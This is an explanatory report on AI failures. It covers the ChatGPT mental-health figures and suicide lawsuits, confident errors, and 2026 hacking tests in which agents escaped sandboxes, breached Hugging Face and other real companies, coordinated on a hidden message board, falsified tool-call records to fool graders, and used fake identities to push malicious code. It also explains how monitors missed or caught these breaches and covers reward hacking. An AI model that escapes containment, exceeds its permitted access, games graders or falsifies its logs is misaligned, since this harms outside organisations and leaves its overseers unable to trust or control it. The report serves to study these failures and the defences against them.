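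Anthropic's quality tests missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The first bug also initially affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Suppose that Claude normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 40% of those affected by the bug (invented figures). Its average score would then fall from 80% to 79.7%, which is too small a drop to detect with a test of 1,000 questions, where the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points.

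On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the bug far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. On the same assumptions, the average would fall to 73.6%, which a test of that size should detect. But the test would have to run on the servers that customers use, and Anthropic was not running its quality tests there continuously. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change.

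The complaints were also confusing. The system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so one user could get a series of bad answers while another noticed nothing. Each bug had different symptoms, and the bugs affected Anthropic's own service much more than the versions of Claude sold through Amazon and Google. Anthropic's privacy rules made the bugs harder to find because they limit when engineers can read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. Those rules protect customers, and Anthropic chose to build better tools for investigating complaints rather than loosen the rules.

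Anthropic has also developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. An operator could similarly send a fixed set of questions to its own product every day, which would help it notice faults the developer has missed.

### How often do people in crisis turn to ChatGPT?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the first two columns of figures below, along with test results for an updated GPT-5. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that the shares of users correspond to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

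| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Test answers acceptable, previous GPT-5 | Test answers acceptable, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI warns that the estimates could change materially. False alarms can make up much of the count, as with any monitor for rare events. To use invented figures, if the detector caught 80% of cases but wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else, a true share of 0.03% would show up as 0.07%. The detector would also miss people who never mention their distress.

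OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were difficult, and an automated grader scored the answers. Clinicians judged the updated GPT-5 less favorably, finding that it gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the remaining failures may reflect disagreement about what a good answer is. OpenAI estimated that undesired answers in real traffic had fallen by 65% to 80% since August.

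### Why long conversations are harder

In August 2025 OpenAI said that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might direct someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. The model bases each answer on the whole conversation, so a long exchange full of despair or delusion probably makes its later answers more despairing or delusional.

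Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. If a model handled 99.9% of messages properly and its errors were independent, it would make at least one error in about 63% of conversations with 1,000 messages (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A single bad answer may matter a lot to someone in crisis, so developers need to test whole conversations as well as single replies.

OpenAI has since built such a test from real situations it considered likely to cause failures. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT also now suggests breaks during long sessions and can pass a sensitive conversation to a safer model. Metz, a Bloomberg reporter, writes that OpenAI also added parental controls, including alerts when ChatGPT detects that a teenager may be in distress. It's hard to know how many people these measures help, because OpenAI's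 published results cover the models' answers and not what happened to users.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. According to Courthouse News, the parents say that over several months ChatGPT went from helping their son with homework to affirming his despair and helping him plan his death.

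They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). If so, the failure resembles the Tumbler Ridge case, in which OpenAI spotted the danger but did not respond adequately. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) also reports an allegation that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm.

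OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It said he had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. It also said his full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the filing), and argued that he had broken its terms of use. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

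Neither side's main facts settle whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. ChatGPT could have given a hundred good answers and still done harm with a few bad ones, but the bad answers don't prove that he would have lived without them. His earlier suicidal thoughts make other causes more plausible, though they might also have made him more vulnerable to encouragement. Under California law, a defendant's conduct generally has to be a substantial factor in the harm, so ChatGPT would not have to be the only cause. OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o two weeks after Adam died, so that update can't explain his death, and any fault would have to lie in the version before it.

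### Does ChatGPT make people worse?

OpenAI's weekly figures can't show whether ChatGPT makes users' mental health better or worse. Among 800 million people, many will be in crisis in any week whether or not they use a chatbot. Some may turn to ChatGPT because they are already unwell, some may get worse because of what it tells them, and others may get help sooner. All three groups would appear in the same count.

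OpenAI could learn more from its own A/B tests. Because the company can assign model versions at random, the two groups of users should start out equally distressed, and a later difference would be evidence that one version is worse for them. OpenAI would need about a million users in each group for a week to have a good chance of detecting a 10% change in a rate of 0.15%. It would also have to interpret the result carefully, since people may confide suicidal thoughts more often to a version that makes them feel understood. Following up with volunteers, or linking their chats to medical records with their consent, would give better evidence of actual harm.

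Comparing versions of ChatGPT would still not show whether it is better or worse than no chatbot. To find out, researchers would need to compare people with and without access, which would be hard to do ethically with people in crisis.

### What the courts have decided so far

The lawsuits have multiplied, but the reported rulings are about procedure. In November 2025, the families of four people who died by suicide, along with three other plaintiffs, filed seven suits alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune (2025)). In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases, including the Raines'. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that the chatbot reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users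 information about how to harm themselves.

By July there were about two dozen such suits, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). On 1 December, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reported 33 coordinated cases. The growing number of suits is weak evidence that chatbots caused the harm, because publicity and law firms' interest also bring in new cases.

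In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI had argued that the case overlapped too much with one in a state court, so the judge didn't have to decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths. The same month, a state judge ordered OpenAI to keep another man's ChatGPT account blocked until a hearing in May, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported. His former girlfriend said that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her.

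Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). This may be easier to prove than wrongful death, because a state can compare OpenAI's public statements with what its staff knew and does not have to show why a particular person died. The US Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over consumer protection.

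### Confident mistakes

False answers are a more ordinary problem, and they affect many more people. In a test published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. In 31% the sources were missing, misleading or wrong, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Because the 45% includes sourcing problems, the 20% is a better estimate of how often the assistants seriously misinformed people.

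Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The answers date from mid-2025 and all four companies have released better models since, so the rates may well be lower now. The broadcasters also chose the questions, which were not a random sample of what people ask.

Users have trouble spotting AI assistants' errors because the assistants rarely express doubt. In March 2025 Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked them to identify each article. The tools got more than 60% wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but signalled uncertainty only 15 times.

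Training and testing probably encourage models to guess. Researchers at OpenAI argued in September 2025 that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model then scores best by guessing whenever it is unsure. If it lost three points for a wrong answer instead, guessing would improve its expected score only when it was more than 75% likely to be right. Developers would also have to accept a model that answers fewer questions, which many users would dislike.

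Such errors could do the most damage in medical answers. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. No court has yet tested either claim.

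Air Canada has already had to pay a small sum for a false statement by its chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, although it later admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said it would update them.

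Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, and that he could have checked the linked page. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

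The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot predated ChatGPT. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, so operators that let a language model answer customers should expect similar claims. Moffatt could prove his case because he had kept a screenshot. An operator that logs its chatbot's answers and regularly compares a sample with its policies could find such a mistake before a customer relies on it.

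## What happened when AI models under test reached real computer systems?

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real companies during tests of their hacking ability. Unlike in ordinary use, the testers had told the models to attack something and had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work, because they wanted to measure what the models could do. The breaches are therefore poor evidence of how often an agent doing office work would attack anyone, but better evidence of what can happen when a test environment fails to contain a model and nobody is watching closely. The milder acts on real websites that Anthropic disclosed in October mostly came from more ordinary tasks.

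Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret text, called the flag, to prove that it got in.

### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a specific software flaw. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package store that fetched files from outside. The store was therefore a possible way out of the sandbox, and because many agents shared it, they could also use it to leave each other messages.

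The sequence of events below comes from OpenAI and from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

1. On 8 July agents reached the internet through the package store. They also began leaving one another notes in the names of its folders, which grew into a message board.
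2. On 10 July an agent found 14 exposed access tokens for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It posted them on the board.
3. Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal some of their own credentials. By that afternoon agents were running commands on those servers.
4. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. They also downloaded four private code repositories.
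5. At about 01:30 on 12 July many of the agents stopped at once, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Of 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, some only briefly. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

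METR's investigation was independent but narrow. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could redact what they published. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They didn't catch it lying but could not rule out that it had lied.

### Why would an agent attack a company to pass a test?

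Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that were allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they obtained each flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the calculated flags would have received full marks. Instead of submitting them, hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool the grader they expected.

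According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, whereas OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions. In both accounts, they were trying to get a passing score. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others, occasionally under pressure from agents acting as recruiters. METR thinks the group achieved several things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

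The agents also tried to falsify the record of their work, and offline monitoring is useful only if that record is accurate. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, METR found tool calls where the recorded command was not the one that ran. All of these were small tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated grader, not people. OpenAI wrote that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. But METR found the altered output in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, which contradicts OpenAI's statement unless the monitors read a different log.

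### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI had noticed parts of this behaviour weeks earlier.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | It describes no response |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced the scans to ExploitGym, but advised that the test need not stop |
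| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package store, which had crashed under their traffic | Staff took the store offline, rebuilt it with fixes and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity on OpenAI's own research systems | Staff stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the intrusion to agents that had gained control of part of its own research infrastructure. Staff investigating that takeover had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion.

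Several safeguards failed. The sandbox relied on a shared service that the agents could exploit, and many agents used the same credentials for it. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover these tests. The security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the people who received it let the test continue. Restarting on 7 July was probably the most serious mistake, because staff by then knew that agents had taken over the package store. The rebuilt store kept the agents off the internet for less than two days. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

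### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff noticed that the review had missed some runs with internet access. One of these contained a fourth incident, from January.

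Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. Finding known cases again is a fairly easy test of the search, so it could have missed a few less obvious ones.

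All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

| Model | How it left the exercise | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | Broke into an outside organisation's system and read one person's personal information | It used up its budget |
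| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | Copied user data and, in one run, deleted a user's account | It lost access |
| Mythos 5 | It decided to plant a software package that the fictional company's staff would install | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out |
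| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Many email providers required a phone number, so it tried to find money to pay for one. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted, and it published the package. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

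At first, Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything. Without the search, they might never have learned of the break-ins.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told Claude that there was no internet, and in its reasoning Claude repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. On this view, Claude attacked real companies because of a mistake its testers had caused.

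In September Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now also blames the models' biased reasoning, in which they interpret evidence in whatever way lets them continue, and their recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, while the model was pursuing the flag, it clearly made that judgement at only about 1% of its steps.

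The researchers also ran resampling experiments. They took the transcript up to a chosen moment, edited what the model had just seen or been told, and let the model continue from there many times. Another model graded each continuation. If only a false belief had driven the attack, evidence against that belief should have stopped it.

| Model | Change to the transcript | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
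| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | At one point it acknowledged that the internet might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were allowed | It stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came last, but 40% if it came three turns earlier |
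| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | It acted against the company in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It acted in 23%, nearly always only to read |
| Internal research model | Permission to give up without a penalty | It always gave up soon after losing its target |

These results make the July explanation much weaker for Mythos 5, which usually continued unless the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, so a notice about permission worked better than proof that the company existed, which did not work. When researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it answered every time that nobody had.

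When researchers reran the research model from the moment it had stopped by itself, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original stop had made it look like the encouraging case in July. If each further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If the chances were strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

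In these experiments, comparisons between edited and unedited versions are more reliable than the rates, because a Claude model invented the tool results in the longer reruns and a model that has already misbehaved for hundreds of steps may continue in the same way. The experiments also do not settle whether Mythos 5 recognised, without saying so, that it was on the real internet. Tools that read its internal activity found signs of this at 44 of the 234 steps where it referred to a simulation, but those tools can produce false explanations.

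Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened without the configuration mistake, which left the tests less isolated than intended. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### A test with the internet left on

In a separate case in late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, so no leak was involved. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

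In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

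AISI's security staff noticed the behaviour on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour, but it had begun three days earlier. AISI found no harm from it, though it acknowledged that in several cases only an alert person had prevented harm.

This case makes it harder to attribute the Anthropic incidents entirely to a connection left open by mistake or to impossible tasks. AISI's testers had opened the connection on purpose. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

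### Which monitors would have caught the breaches?

Anthropic ran several of its monitors over the first three incidents afterwards.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% | Blocked 7% |
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | Missed (flagged about 1% of actions) | Caught (about 50%) | Caught |
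| New real-time monitor for sandbox escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The offline monitor missed the worst incident because it accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. But removing the reasoning doesn't always help. The monitor caught the research model only because that model eventually wrote that it had harmed a real company. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. It might be safer to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

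The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The test instructions described a hacking exercise, and this triggered the cybersecurity classifiers. Testers switch these classifiers off because they would have blocked the test itself. Anthropic built the new real-time monitor after the incidents, when it already knew what to look for.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's claims. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says that, in early experiments, Codex's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both claims are plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But in June, OpenAI's staff received an alert and let the test continue.

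### Did training teach the models to do this?

OpenAI and Anthropic both suspect that reward hacking is a cause, since a model rewarded for cheating in training may also cheat in other situations. OpenAI found examples in its records. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. This kind of cheating became more common during the training runs that led to the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

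Anthropic tested the idea by deliberately training a large model on 80 flawed environments, which are practice tasks packaged with the software that scores them. Each came from Anthropic's real training work and either had been cheated on or was open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside companies. It also tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic found that the model carried out a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

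The model did not behave this way before the extra training, which is good evidence that reward hacking can cause such behaviour, but not proof that it caused the real incidents. Anthropic used a much higher concentration of flawed environments than a normal training run contains. Such environments were not rare in normal training, though. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for cheating, broken tasks or other faults.

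Anthropic built a few training environments that made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without, then released the one without because staff found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now calls leaving these environments out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of them scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

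### Are newer models safer?

Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, with a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution. Anthropic then counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outside system. In a second simulation, models were given ordinary software tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of their sandbox.

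| Model | Hacking exercise: runs with severe harm | Software tasks: runs with an escape attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far less harm in the hacking exercise than Mythos 5, but more than Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Mythos 5 therefore looks unusually bad, so the fall from 82% to about 30% is weak evidence of steady progress. The improvement in escape attempts is clearer.

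All these rates are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with severe harm, the model had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. A model that attacks only what it correctly identifies as a simulation is less worrying than one that attacks real companies, but Mythos 5 had also confidently judged the real internet to be fake.

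### How the tests have changed

OpenAI removed the shared package store from the research systems that run these tests. It now runs high-risk agents in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls, so one flaw should no longer let them out. It is also building a way for staff to stop every run of a particular test at once.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. By default, the sandbox must have no internet connection, and testers must check this before each test. They should first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Instructions must state what is off limits as an order, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of saying there is no connection. The order still applies if the testers are wrong about the network. A real-time monitor that has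 been given the limits must watch each run and end it if the model crosses them.

AISI will now require a reason for allowing internet access, and is adding finer network controls and real-time monitoring.

AISI and Anthropic also want testers to confirm that each task has a permitted solution. This should remove one of the strongest pressures to cheat, but it's difficult for the hardest tests. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and it isn't always easy to tell which ones. Testers can prove a task is possible by solving it, but to find out whether a new model is better than every earlier one, they need some tasks nobody has solved yet.

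## How are failures found, counted and reported?

Most known AI failures became public either because someone outside the company noticed them or because the company searched its own records and chose to publish what it found. Neither route produces a complete list, so the public record is patchy.

### Who notices first

A developer's monitors can catch failures outsiders can't see, but the developer decides whether to disclose them. Users quickly notice strange answers, though they can rarely tell what caused them. Victims notice at once when a database is deleted but may never find out that someone copied it. Researchers can find a flaw before attackers do, as Aim Labs did with Copilot, and journalists can learn about failures from staff, as the Financial Times did with Kiro. Courts are slow and mostly act after the harm, but they can force a company to hand over documents it would not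 publish voluntarily.

| Failure | Who found it | From event to discovery | From discovery to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's deleted database, April 2026 | The victim | Within a day | Within a day |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | The victim | About 2 days | 3 days |
| Flattering version of GPT-4o, April 2025 | Users and OpenAI | 2 days | 2 days at most |
| Faults in Claude's answers, August 2025 | Users, then Anthropic | 3–4 weeks | 2–3 weeks |
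| Kiro outage, December 2025 | Amazon | Probably at once | About 2 months, through journalists |
| False murder tip, July 2026 | Anthropic | 72 days | 11 days |
| Visa applications by Claude, from May 2026 | Anthropic | Not public | Up to 5 months after the event |
| Biology filter missing for contractors, from May 2025 | Anthropic | 11 months | About 4 months |

Failures with an obvious victim were found within days, while less visible ones went undetected until the developer looked for them. Anthropic's October disclosure included visa applications submitted by a model in testing. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August through the State Department's public web form. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic notified it of the applications on 8 October.

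Typical delays are probably longer than the table shows, because it includes only failures that somebody has found. A failure that began in May 2026 and is found in 2028 isn't in the table yet. The same bias affects the AI Incident Database's "Reporting Lag" chart, which measures the time from each incident to the first report about it.

Finding one failure can lead to finding many others. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models. The notices covered cases where a model had bypassed security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed a website or service. Many of these organisations might never have heard from OpenAI if Hugging Face had not caught the July break-in.

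Employees can also reveal failures, but at some risk to themselves. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers who report dangers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them told reporters of having been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation, Duball writes. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, the dismissals will probably make other employees more careful about what they tell outsiders.

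### What the incident trackers count

Several organisations collect news reports of AI failures. The AI Incident Database relies largely on people. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026, which brought the incident numbers up to 1,618. The roundup for November to January listed 108.

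That is a 37% rise, but it partly reflects what the editors chose to research. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election and then searched older local coverage. Some of the other new entries describe events from 2023 or earlier.

Most entries have little to do with supervising chatbots or agents. The largest groups are scams (27 incidents) and political manipulation (25), and in many of these cases the AI system did what its user wanted. Only 11 incidents fall under agents and cybersecurity, and another 11 under chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar risks. Each incident is counted once, however many people it affects, so an agent that tried to delete one researcher's emails counts as much as a moderation system that reportedly banned more than 8,000 Discord users by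 mistake.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates most of its tracking of AI incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its data supplier processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. An AI system then labels each event an incident if harm has occurred, a hazard if harm could plausibly follow, or neither. In early December 2026 the OECD listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards, up from about 18,935 three weeks earlier.

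The OECD's total is about twelve times the AI Incident Database's, partly because it includes hazards. On 1 December, the OECD's newest entry was a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could make asset prices collapse, which isn't a failure of a deployed system.

MIT's tracker uses a language model to add labels to cases from the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* reports that about half the cases were intentional and only 2% happened before deployment. The share before deployment may be low partly because journalists rarely learn what happens in a developer's tests.

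### Why a rising count doesn't show a rising rate

Counts of AI incidents have risen. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that the AI Incident Database's figures rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Globaia, a site that keeps its own list of incidents, cites a count of 362 incidents in 2025 from Stanford's AI Index, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022.

The number of reported incidents is roughly *Npd*, where *N* is the number of times people use AI systems, *p* is the chance that a use causes harm, and *d* is the chance that a harmful case gets reported. Only *p* measures how safe the systems are. Suppose people use AI systems a billion times in one year, one use in a million causes harm, and the press reports 10% of the harmful cases. Incident trackers will count 100 cases. If use triples the next year, *p* halves, and the press reports 20% of the harmful cases, the trackers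 will count 300, even though the systems are safer.

Real use has grown about as fast as in this invented example. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by about 60% between April and October 2025, a bigger rise in six months than the database had in a typical year. The number of ChatGPT users is the wrong denominator for incidents involving robotaxis or deepfakes, but nobody publishes a good one for AI systems as a whole.

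The OECD tries to correct for press attention by dividing incidents by all AI news, and finds that their share has fallen. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the OECD's incident monitor, described the share as stable. The share doesn't measure how often systems fail, because more stories about AI investment would lower it without making any system safer. Journalists' interests also shift between subjects such as child safety and cyberattacks, as the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) describes. Comparing years is also difficult because editors keep adding old cases, so past totals change, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns.

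A rising count of reported failures is weak evidence of whether the failure rate is rising or falling. The trackers are much more useful for learning that a kind of failure can happen and how it happens.

### Crashes per mile

Failure rates are much easier to calculate for driverless cars, because companies can count the miles the cars drive. Six of the incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July involve Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company. Whether that is a good or bad record depends on how many miles its cars drove.

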